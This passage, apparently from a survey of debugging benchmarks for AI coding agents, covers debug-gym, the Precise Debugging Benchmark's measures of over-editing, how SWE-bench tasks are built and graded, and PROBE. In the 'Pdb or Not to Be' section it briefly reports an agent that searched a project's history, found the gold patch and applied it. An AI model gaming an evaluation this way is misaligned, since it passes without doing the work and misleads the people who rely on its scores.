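A model can also gather its own evidence, as agents on SWE-bench often do by running the project's tests. Programmers have a more specialised tool, the interactive debugger. It pauses a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and lets the user inspect the values of variables before continuing. Python comes with one called pdb.

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft test environment in which agents can use pdb, the Python debugger. In one example, a program downloads a table of Titanic passengers and crashes because the table has no column named "Price". The right name is not in the code, so the agent sets a breakpoint at line 10 (`b 10`), runs the program to that line (`c`), and prints the column names (`p df.columns`). It finds "prix", the French word for price, and corrects the line.

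The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench tasks. Each agent had up to 50 steps and 10 edits per task. One agent had no debugger, one had a debugger from the start, and one got a debugger only after five edits. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | No debugger | From the start | After five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
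| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The stronger models made large gains with the debugger, but they were compared with a poorly equipped agent that could open files, edit them and run the tests, but couldn't run a small script of its own. The experiment shows that looking inside a running program helps, but not necessarily that a debugger is the best way to do it. All the agents could also read the grading tests, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary SWE-bench results.

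Yuan and colleagues concluded that the agents were still far from using the tools well. Microsoft's *Debug-gym*, a shorter account of the project, attributes this to training data that contain few examples of step-by-step debugging.

Garg and Huang (2026), in *Debug2Fix*, gave the debugger to a separate helper agent and blocked all edits until the main agent had called the helper at least once. On GitBug-Java, a set of Java bugs, this raised GPT-5's score from 60.2% to 73.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75.7% to 85.5%, according to *Interactive Debugging for Coding Agents* (2026). GPT-5 gained less on SWE-bench Live, a set of Python tasks, rising from 31.2% to 36.2%. These results combine the effects of the debugger, the second agent, and the rule that forces the main agent to investigate before editing.

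Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, separated these effects better by replacing a tool instead of adding one. One agent had a shell, from which it could run any program, and the other had the debugger pdb and a restricted way to run Python scripts. Their harnesses were otherwise nearly identical, although the debugger agent had to use pdb before it could edit. Each agent attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times with each of two open models. With Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agent solved 56.7% and the debugger agent 49.6%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were 56.7% and 40.3%.

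A weaker tool could still be worth having if it solved different tasks. In any single pair of runs, the debugger agent did solve some tasks that the shell agent missed. But two runs of the same agent also solve different tasks, just by chance. To allow for this, Magnuson and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds when one uses the shell and the other the debugger:

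$$\text{pass}_X\text{@}2 = 1 - \frac{(3-c_{\text{shell}})(3-c_{\text{debugger}})}{9}$$

Here each c is the number of successes in three runs on a task, and the fraction is the chance that both runs fail when one of each kind is chosen at random. Averaged over all tasks, the mixed pair solved 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Two shell runs did better, at 62.7% and 64.7%. Adding a debugger to the shell agent did not help either.

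Both models may have had more practice with shells. Magnuson and colleagues note that SWE-bench Verified was among the sources for Nemotron's training data. They also describe SWE-PDB, another 2026 project, in which models rarely inspected running programs until further training improved both their use of the debugger and their results. A shell can also be too powerful for a fair test. In an early run, the Nemotron agent searched the project's history, found the gold patch and applied it. Magnuson and colleagues then removed the history.

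For short programs, the newest models hardly need any of these tools. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, implanted 610 single-line bugs in LeetCode solutions and asked three recent models to name the faulty line. The models found between 98.2% and 99.9% of the bugs from the problem description and code alone. The researchers also rewrote the programs without changing what they do, for instance by renaming variables and restructuring loops, to make memorised solutions less useful. The weakest model, Luna 6, still found 96.7% of the bugs in the rewritten programs. Encouraging the models to use a debugger and test scripts raised Luna 6 to 98.8% and left the strongest, Sol 6.1, at 99.9%. It also multiplied token use by 15 to 27, depending on the model.

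When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. They more often ran short scripts, which gave most of the same benefit. The models in FeedbackEval were much weaker, so its ranking of feedback may no longer apply to programs this small. The value of such tools can differ greatly even between two fairly recent models. In an earlier experiment that Daxerer and colleagues cite, optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate on disguised LeetCode bugs from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%.

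## Precise Debugging Benchmark: repairing a program or rewriting it

DebugBench and FeedbackEval grade repairs only by tests, so a one-line fix gets the same score as a complete rewrite, and a patch that fixes two of three bugs gets no credit.

Repairs of the same bug can differ greatly in size. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, describe a short Python function with an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and special treatment of missing values. Both repairs pass the same five tests, but a programmer reviewing the change needs longer to read 60 new lines than one, and any of them could do something the tests don't cover.

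Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the Precise Debugging Benchmark (PDB) to measure whether a model repairs a program or rewrites it. PDB runs the usual tests but also counts how many bugs the model fixed and how many of its edits were necessary.

### Bugs with a known fix

Judging whether a patch is too large requires knowing the smallest patch that works. PDB obtains that patch by implanting bugs in correct programs. The programs come from BigCodeBench (tasks that rely on software libraries), LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems) and SWE-smith (code from GitHub projects).

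To create a single-line bug, a script picks a type of bug, a set of lines, and whether to add, delete or replace a line. GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then makes the change. The prompt specifies a hard bug and rules out easy ones such as typos. PDB keeps the changed program only if it fails the tests. Chai and colleagues also tried inserting bugs with simple rules, but leading models scored at least 90% on both tests and precision for those bugs, which left little to compare.

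To create a multi-line bug, a model changes a block of neighbouring lines. Restoring only some of those lines might repair the program, in which case the supposed smallest fix is too big. PDB therefore tries the partial fixes. If the bug covers four lines, there are 14 ways to restore some of them but not all, and every one must fail the tests. Chai and colleagues call a bug that passes this check "atomic". In the SWE-smith files, a block can have up to 30 lines and over a billion partial fixes, so the researchers only tried restoring one line at a time.

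PDB then combines several bugs in one program, keeping single-line bugs at least three lines apart and multi-line bugs at least five. This spacing makes one bug less likely to affect the repair of another, but it can't rule this out, because distant lines may use the same variable.

There are two sets of tasks:

- **PDB-Single** has 5,751 programs from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, each with one to four single-line bugs. Chai and colleagues started with 7,589 and removed those that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly, which lowers all the scores.
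- **PDB-Wild** has 484 programs with up to three multi-line bugs each. Of these, 256 come from the longer BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench programs and 228 from 32 files in six GitHub projects.

### Edit-level precision and bug-level recall

Suppose a program has k bugs. Let Eᵢ be the lines that the gold patch changes to fix bug i, and Ê all the lines that the model changed. For each bug, PDB looks for the model's matching edits, mainly by their position. It then builds a program Ĉᵢ in which the model's edits deal with bug i and the gold patch deals with all the others. F(Ĉᵢ) is 1 if this program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The two measures are:

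$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(\hat{C}_i)\,|E_i| \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(\hat{C}_i)$$

Recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that were necessary to fix them. The table shows possible patches for a program with two one-line bugs.

| Patch | Lines edited | Precision | Recall | Tests |
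|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes both bugs and nothing else | 2 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| Fixes both bugs and edits eight other lines | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | pass |
| Fixes one bug and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | fail |
| Fixes both bugs, but two other edits break something | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | fail |

In the second row, each bug needed one line, so the precision is 2/10.

A good fix can be slightly longer than the gold patch, so PDB allows a few extra lines per bug. In the formula for precision, it replaces |Eᵢ| with

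$$\min\left(m_i,\; |E_i| + \varepsilon\right)$$

where mᵢ is the smallest run of the model's edited lines that still fixes bug i. The tolerance ε is 2 for PDB-Single and 1 for PDB-Wild. On PDB-Single, a one-line bug can therefore earn credit for up to three lines, but only if the model's fix really needs them. The ten-line patch still scores 0.2 if one line is enough for each bug. If each fix needs three lines, it scores 6/10.

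Neither measure covers speed. A rewrite that makes the program slower loses points only for its size, whereas CUDABeaver also measures the lost speed.

### Similar pass rates, different repairs

Chai and colleagues tested nine models on PDB-Single and told all of them to make minimal edits.

| Model | Tasks passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
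| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.0% | 51.7% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 64.8% | 56.6% | 72.7% |
| Grok Code Fast | 58.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost the same share of tasks, but Claude's precision was 32 points higher. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking came first on tests and second to last on precision. The models ranked in the same order on the full set of 7,589 programs, so removing easy tasks didn't cause this ranking.

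GPT-5.1-Codex also has a recall below its pass rate, even though a program that passes should have no bugs left. This happens because PDB can't always match edits to individual bugs once a model has restructured the code, and it counts the unmatched bugs as missed. Recall is therefore too low for models that rewrite a lot.

Complete rewrites are less common than the paper's subtitle, "Is Your Model Debugging or Regenerating?", suggests. Chai and colleagues read 240 imperfect patches. Among those that passed the tests and fixed every bug but had imperfect precision, only 7.8% replaced the whole solution. Two thirds made the right fix but also changed correct code, for example by renaming variables. Another 13.7% made a correct but overlong fix, and 9.8% added a redundant check.

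On PDB-Wild, which includes newer models, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of the tasks with 60.9% precision, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with 77.8% precision. OpenAI's model is still less precise than Anthropic's, but both improved on earlier models from the same companies. On the same set, GPT-5.1-Codex had 37.1% precision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 85.1%, with 77.8% precision, so a model doesn't have to make large edits to pass the tests.

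### Loops, agents and training

Chai and colleagues gave models up to three chances to revise their answers on 500 BigCodeBench tasks. In one version the models saw only their failed attempts, and in the other they also saw the tests and error messages. Both versions raised pass rates and recall, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of any agent, at only about 50%.

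This is not very surprising, because the loop stops when the program passes and does not reward a smaller patch. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent fixing a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool. The agent first changed an unrelated part of the code. A failed test then led it to the right file, where it fixed the bug. The final patch passed but still included the unrelated change.

Training on tests can have a similar effect. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in two ways and tested it on HumanEvalFix. The paper also counted how often the model passed without editing more than the reference fix did.

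| Training reward | Passed | Passed with a minimal edit |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Correctness, with a penalty for large edits | 91.2% | 81.6% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the model pass more often but edit more. Adding the penalty raised the pass rate slightly further and made the edits far smaller. Ke and colleagues note that most training for code repair rewards only correctness, so such training is a likely cause of over-editing in larger models too.

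Memorised solutions seem to matter less. Chai and colleagues had models rewrite the original programs before implanting the bugs, so that memorised solutions would no longer match, and average precision rose by only about three points.

### How much depends on the prompt

The main PDB prompt includes "ONLY fix the bugs. Make minimal edits." When Chai and colleagues left out such instructions, precision dropped sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%. A high score on PDB therefore partly reflects how well a model follows instructions and may not predict how the model behaves when a user just asks for a fix.

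Zhu and colleagues found a smaller effect with 400 BigCodeBench programs that had one or two bugs inserted by rule. Half of these programs can be fixed by changing one token. Averaged over 50 combinations of model and settings, passing repairs unnecessarily changed about 20% of a program's tokens. This fell to 13% when the prompt ended with "but keep as much of the original code as possible", and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5 cut its unnecessary edits almost in half, while Claude Opus 4.7 made about as many as before because it had made few to begin with. The ordinary prompt may have encouraged additions by asking the model to "fix and complete" the function.

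On real projects, asking for small edits seems to do less. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The median system's successful patches had 122% more changes than the developers' patches, and prompts that asked for minimal patches hardly helped. Luo and colleagues linked the excess to repeated refinement and to giving the model a lot of surrounding code. Several simple ways of shrinking finished patches lost between 49 and 217 solved tasks. A small model trained to shorten patches reduced the average excess from 242% to 4% without lowering the number of tasks solved.

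### Deciding which edits are unnecessary

A large patch to a real project may be large because it includes useful tests and documentation. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. In the code itself, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developers did.

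Goel and colleagues then removed each changed block of code in turn to see whether the tests still passed. They tried three definitions of a necessary block:

| A block is necessary if removing it ... | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developers' patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| changes the program's behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

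The first definition is too harsh, because it labels a third of the developers' code blocks unnecessary, and most of those affect the program. The second favours the developers, because it uses their own patch as the standard. The third gives credit for changes nobody asked for. Whether models over-edit more than people on real projects therefore depends on the definition.

Differences between models are clearer. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but by the first definition, Gemini left 3.6 times as many unnecessary blocks of code per task as Claude.

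PDB largely avoids the problem of definition because the original program shows what the code looked like before the bug. But undoing the bug isn't always the only good repair, or the best one. When Zhu and colleagues had someone check 100 passing repairs with unusually large edits, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. In PDB, 1.9% of the imprecise patches that Chai and colleagues read had lost points for fixing a bug that was already in the original program.

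Real bugs also often need larger repairs. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified change 13.3 lines on average, and a small edit may repair only part of the problem. In an example from *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026), the mathematics library SymPy returned 0 instead of n for the sum of all entries of an n-by-n identity matrix. An agent's first patch corrected the individual entries, but the sum was still wrong until the agent also changed the code for sums.

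In other cases, a large patch is a sign that the agent missed the cause. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that doubled a figure's resolution when a user reloaded it. An agent changed four files that display figures, and its patch failed. The developers fixed the bug by changing three lines in the code that saves figures.

Human judgements broadly support the two measures of edit size. Experienced programmers rated how targeted the PDB patches were, and their ratings correlated with precision at 0.72. In Zhu and colleagues' study, three developers compared pairs of passing repairs. When a majority preferred one repair for ease of review, it was the one with the smaller excess 95% of the time.

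There is less evidence that PDB's bugs are realistic. Chai and colleagues showed experts 100 programs from PDB and 100 from DebugBench, and asked whether each bug was natural or written by a language model. The experts were right 55% of the time, about what guessing would give. Chai and colleagues conclude that experts can't reliably tell PDB bugs from natural ones, but the study compared two sets of artificial bugs, because GPT-4 wrote the ones in DebugBench.

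### Wrong patches that pass

PDB still relies on tests to decide whether a fix works. Chai and colleagues estimated how often those tests accept a wrong program by submitting 216 passing patches that differed from the gold patch to LeetCode's judge, which has more tests. The judge rejected four, or 1.85%. With so few rejections, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.7%. The sample came only from the LiveCodeBench part of PDB-Single, so the figure may not hold for library code or GitHub projects. The figure also doesn't cover other reasons a maintainer might refuse a patch.

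The four rejected patches had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones. Chai and colleagues suggest that low precision can help identify patches that only appear to work. This is plausible because a larger rewrite can introduce more mistakes, but four patches are very little evidence. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) found no such pattern in repairs of security flaws. Its tool, Kumushi, made unrelated edits in 38 of the 129 patches that fixed the root cause and in 5 of the 23 that only treated a symptom.

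## SWE-bench: real GitHub issues graded by hidden tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of large software projects, whereas DebugBench, FeedbackEval and PDB rely mainly on implanted bugs in short programs. Each task is a problem that a user or developer reported, and SWE-bench grades the model's patch with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

### How 93,139 pull requests became 2,294 tasks

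On GitHub, people report bugs and ask for features by opening an "issue". A developer who wants to change the code submits a "pull request", a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them in two steps.

The first step kept merged pull requests that resolved at least one issue and changed the project's tests. A script recognised the issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" and the tests from words such as "test" in a file's path. This left 11,407 candidates, or 12% of the pull requests.

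In the second step, Jimenez and colleagues installed each candidate's project as it stood just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. They then applied the rest of the pull request, which serves as the gold patch, and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran and at least one test went from fail to pass. They also dropped candidates whose tests call a function or class introduced in the pull request, because the issue usually doesn't give its name and a model could hardly guess it.

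| Project | Pull requests | After the first step | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy (algebra) | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx (documentation) | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Eight others | 44,207 | 4,816 | 642 |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Django and SymPy together supply 54% of the tasks. Since every task has equal weight, the overall score depends heavily on how well a model handles those two projects. A model's success rate can vary widely between projects. In one of the first experiments, Claude 2 solved 15.9% of the tasks from Requests, a small library for web requests, but only 6.2% of those from Django and 1.9% of those from SymPy.

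Some tasks are feature requests rather than bugs. Of the labels developers attached to the issues, 481 mark a bug or a regression (something that used to work but broke) and 167 mark a new feature. Most of the other labels don't show the type of issue, so these counts give only a rough idea of the mix.

### All tests or nothing

A patch resolves a task only if it passes every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test. A test with no result counts as failed. Tests that fail even with the gold patch don't count.

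SWE-bench, like DebugBench, gives no partial credit. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks one old test scores 0, the same as a patch that changes nothing. Few of the failed patches in 2023 were near misses. When a patch could be applied to the code but didn't resolve the task, it usually failed every fail-to-pass test.

The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. About 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the fairness of their grades depends largely on the quality of that test. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still count as a success.

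### One task from issue to verdict

The task `django__django-11099` comes from a 2019 report by Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django has two validators, pieces of code that decide whether a username is acceptable. One allows only English letters and the other allows letters from any alphabet. Both used this pattern:

```
r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The square brackets list the permitted characters: letters, digits, underscores and the symbols `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. The plus sign after the brackets means "one or more of these". `^` matches the start of the text and `$` matches the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, the invisible character that ends a line. The validators therefore accepted the name "alice" followed by a newline.

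Grosse explained this quirk, named both validators and the module that contains them, and suggested the pattern `r'\A[\w.@+-]+\Z'`. Here `\A` matches only at the very start and `\Z` only at the very end. The developer who fixed the bug kept the `^`, because it behaves exactly like `\A` with the settings that Django uses. The gold patch changes two lines:

```
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
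-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'

 class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The model receives the text of the issue and Django's code from just before the fix. Across the Django tasks, that code averages 6,356 files and 407,000 lines. The model doesn't receive the gold patch, the new tests or their names. In the oracle setting, the prompt would also identify the file to edit. For this task, a Hugging Face dataset of these locations lists only `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, which has about 25 lines.

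To grade the answer, the harness restores the old version of Django, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test file. Django already had a test for each validator, with a list of names to accept and a list of names to reject. Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, from a later version of Django, includes a name ending in a newline in both reject lists. That name makes both tests fail on the old code.

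The table shows how these two tests would treat four possible patches, assuming that all the other tests pass.

| Patch | English-letter validator | Any-alphabet validator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$` becomes `\Z` in both patterns (gold patch) | pass | pass | resolved |
| `^` also becomes `\A`, as Grosse suggested | pass | pass | resolved |
| `$` becomes `\Z` in the first pattern only | pass | fail | not resolved |
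| Both validators remove the newline and accept the name | fail | fail | not resolved |

The second patch differs from the gold patch but behaves the same way, so it passes too. The fourth is a reasonable way to handle stray newlines in general, but Grosse had asked for Django to reject names that contain them.

A copy of the task record on Hugging Face lists a third fail-to-pass test, which checks the wording of a help message about passwords that resemble a user's personal information. The gold patch does not affect that message, so the test probably failed on the old code for an unrelated reason, such as a fault in the test run or in the script that reads its log. A model's patch still has to pass this test, so if the failure was random, a correct patch could be graded as a failure.

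This task requires very little diagnosis. Grosse gave the location, the cause and almost the exact repair, so the issue is more like the expert advice in FeedbackEval than an ordinary user's complaint. Other issues provide less information, and a model can fail even with a detailed one. In a Sphinx task that Jimenez and colleagues describe, a documentation heading had the wrong format when a setting was on, and the issue included the suspect code. A model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so its patch failed a hidden test with the setting off.

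### Task sizes and the first scores

Most SWE-bench tasks require small changes to very large programs. A few huge tasks raise the averages, so the medians describe a typical task better.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the issue | 195 words | 140 words |
| Code in the project | 438,000 lines | about 400,000 lines |
| Files in the project | 3,010 | about 1,900 |
| Lines that the gold patch edits | 32.8 | about 15 |
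| Functions that the gold patch edits | 3.0 | 1 |

The largest gold patch edits 5,888 lines.

No model in 2023 could read 438,000 lines at once, so Jimenez and colleagues chose files for the prompt with BM25, a standard search method that ranks files by the words they share with a query. Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. The search often caused failures. In almost half of the tasks, it found none of the files that the gold patch edits when the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code.

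Better search alone would not have helped much, though. In the oracle setting, where Claude 2 received exactly the right files, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues also cut those files down to the lines to edit and 15 lines on either side, it solved 5.9%.

Raising the prompt limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens of code lowered Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 1.22%, even though it increased the average share of the right files included in the prompt from 30% to 51%. The extra files seem to have made it harder for the model to use the right ones.

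The patch format caused part of the difficulty. A patch has to match the existing code exactly, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied when it was given files found by search. Asking for complete files instead of patches lowered Claude 2's score in the oracle setting from 4.8% to 2.2%.

The models of 2023 also edited too little. Claude 2's patches that applied successfully added or removed about 6 lines on average, while the developers' patches for the same tasks changed about 18. More recent models tend to edit too much, as the studies of over-editing found.

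Claude 2 solved similar shares of the tasks from pull requests made before 2023 (4.9%) and after (4.2%). Jimenez and colleagues took this as a sign that models weren't simply reproducing newer versions of the projects that they had seen in training. That inference was reasonable for models that solved so few tasks, but OpenAI later found that stronger models had memorised some of the answers.

These scores are now history. Recent models solve over 80% of SWE-bench Verified, the checked selection.

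An earlier selection, SWE-bench Lite, was meant to make testing cheaper and a little easier. According to the SWE-bench website, it leaves out tasks whose gold patch edits more than one file, has more than three blocks of changes, or creates or deletes a file. It also leaves out tasks whose tests check error messages, which removes one common source of overly strict tests. Claude 2 solved 3.0% of Lite and 2.0% of the full set. The debug-gym experiments used Lite, so their scores are for tasks with unusually compact fixes.

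### Feedback depends on the harness

In the original experiments, each model wrote one patch per issue from a single prompt. It couldn't run the code and got no feedback on whether the patch worked or even applied to the files.

SWE-bench doesn't require this. The rules specify what the model starts with and how to grade the patch, but not how the model produces it, so an agent can generate its own feedback. For the Django task, it could search for the two validators, run one on a name that ends in a newline, see that it accepts the name, change the pattern and try again. It could also add its own test, but that test would only reflect the agent's reading of the issue. If the agent overlooks the second validator, its test probably won't cover it either.

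A model's score on SWE-bench depends heavily on the harness it runs in. SWE-agent, a harness from 2024, gives a model commands to search, view and edit files and to run programs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench with SWE-agent, compared with 1.3% when it was given files chosen by BM25 and produced a single answer.

The harness still affects scores, though usually by less, as comparisons by Epoch AI and by Magnuson and colleagues showed. A gap of a few points between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, unless both were tested with the same harness.

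A harness can also invalidate the test by giving the agent access to the internet or to a project's later history. The projects are public, so the agent may find the gold patch there, as one of Magnuson and colleagues' agents did.

Agents used in practice often have better feedback than SWE-bench allows. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google runs when a developer's change makes tests fail. It starts with the developer's change and the logs from the failing tests. It can edit the code and rerun the same tests, within a limit of 100 tool calls and 30 minutes. Three experienced developers examined its results for 195 test failures and judged 131 of the fixes (67%) correct.

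SWE-bench hides from the model the kind of failing tests that FlowAgent starts from. This makes diagnosis harder but a pass more informative. FlowAgent may edit the failing tests, because developers sometimes change a program's behaviour on purpose and the old tests no longer apply. Passing tests then can't establish whether the fix is right. In general use, FlowAgent produced a fix for 54% of the changes it attempted. Developers applied 44% of the fixes they previewed, although they may have had many reasons for not applying the rest.

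### Untested changes and other languages

A pull request can enter SWE-bench only if it comes with tests. This excludes repairs that developers found too hard to test or not worth testing, such as fixes for a layout that looks wrong on some screens or a crash that happens once in a thousand runs. The requirement also favours well-kept projects. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular packages partly because these tend to have good documentation and thorough tests. A model that does well on them may do worse on a company's neglected internal code.

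All the original tasks are in Python, and none of the 12 projects is mainly software for graphics processors. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same approach to nine other languages, including Java, Go and Rust. It can show whether a model's skill carries over to languages that work differently, such as those whose compilers reject many faulty programs before they run.

SWE-bench Multimodal uses JavaScript projects and issues that contain images, such as a screenshot of a badly drawn chart. In the original set, images appear in 32% of the tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib but only about 2% of all tasks, and the 2023 models couldn't process them. According to the SWE-bench documentation, the public data for Multimodal's test portion, unlike the original set, leaves the gold patch and test fields empty, which makes it harder for the answers to end up in training data.

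SWE-bench Live deals with contamination by adding recent issues. Jimenez and colleagues had suggested this from the start, since their pipeline needs little manual work and can run on pull requests created after a model was trained. A lower score on SWE-bench Live doesn't by itself prove that a model had memorised the older tasks, because newer tasks can be harder for other reasons.

### A speed problem graded by counting

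Some SWE-bench issues are about speed. The task `django__django-11451` came from one of them, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* (Augustin, 2019), which reported that Django did unnecessary work during some logins.

A website can offer several ways to log in, and Django tries them in turn. Its standard method therefore sometimes runs without a username or password, because the user's details were meant for another method. Django nevertheless searched its database for a user with no name. When it found none, it ran the password hasher, which turns a password into a scrambled form for safe storage. Hashing is slow on purpose, to hinder people who try to guess passwords. Augustin suggested stopping early:

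```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The test for this behaviour, which presumably grades the task, is in Debian's copy of *test_auth_backends.py*, from a later version of Django. It tries to log in with no details, with only a username and with only a password. It checks that each attempt makes no database queries or calls to the hasher, but doesn't measure how long the login takes.

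A neighbouring test in the same file, `test_authentication_timing`, also counts hasher calls instead of measuring time, despite its name. It requires Django to run the hasher exactly once during a full login attempt, whether or not the user exists. If Django skipped hashing for unknown users, an attacker could tell from the quick refusal that a username doesn't exist. A patch that saved time this way would fail the test.

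Counting has an advantage over timing because the count doesn't depend on how fast or busy the computer is. But it only covers the operations that the developers thought of. A patch that avoids the query and the hasher but reads a large file from disk at every login would pass the test, and could make logins slower than before.

Tests rarely check speed even this much, because a developer fixing an ordinary bug has little reason to count database queries. SWE-bench has no speed requirement, so a patch can resolve an issue and slow the program down without affecting its score. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that code from language models is often less efficient than code from people, and that running tests isn't enough to guarantee good performance.

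### Finding the bug

Every SWE-bench task begins after somebody has noticed a problem and described it. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find bugs in whole projects without that help.

The researchers took 20 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. They used language models to read 18 months of later changes and identified 2,457 bugs that were in the code on that date and that maintainers later fixed. The agents received the old code without its later history and had no internet access. Another model then compared each bug the agents reported with the list. On an expert-labelled sample, this model found about 98% of the true matches and made almost no false ones.

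Coding agents given a whole project at once reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of those on the list. Paina and colleagues then built a harness that divides each project into small groups of files and examines each group in a separate session. In each session, the agent is given a description of the project and told which functions call each other, and it can still open any other file. This raised the share of bugs found roughly tenfold, a larger effect than most harness changes have had on SWE-bench.

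All ten models still scored low. The table shows some of the results. Recall is the share of the listed bugs that the agent found, and precision is the share of its reports that matched a listed bug.

| Model and reasoning effort | Recall | Precision | Reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
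| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 6.5% | 2,027 | $8 |

Recall depended mostly on how many bugs an agent reported, and spending more on the same model raised recall considerably. The ranking therefore partly reflects effort settings and budgets. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at medium effort, for example, so its low recall doesn't show that it is much worse than the others at finding bugs.

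The low precision doesn't mean that most of the agents' reports were false alarms, because a bug can be real even if nobody fixed it within 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%. They also had a panel of AI judges examine 100 reports from each of nine models, with instructions to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, and the panel confirmed 84% of the reports that weren't on the list. Human graders agreed with the panel on 93% of a sample of 131 reports where both reached a verdict.

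The researchers checked 100 of the list's entries by hand and rejected 12 as errors. If that share holds for the whole list and no agent found any of the faulty entries, the best recall would rise from 20.8% to about 24%, which is still low.

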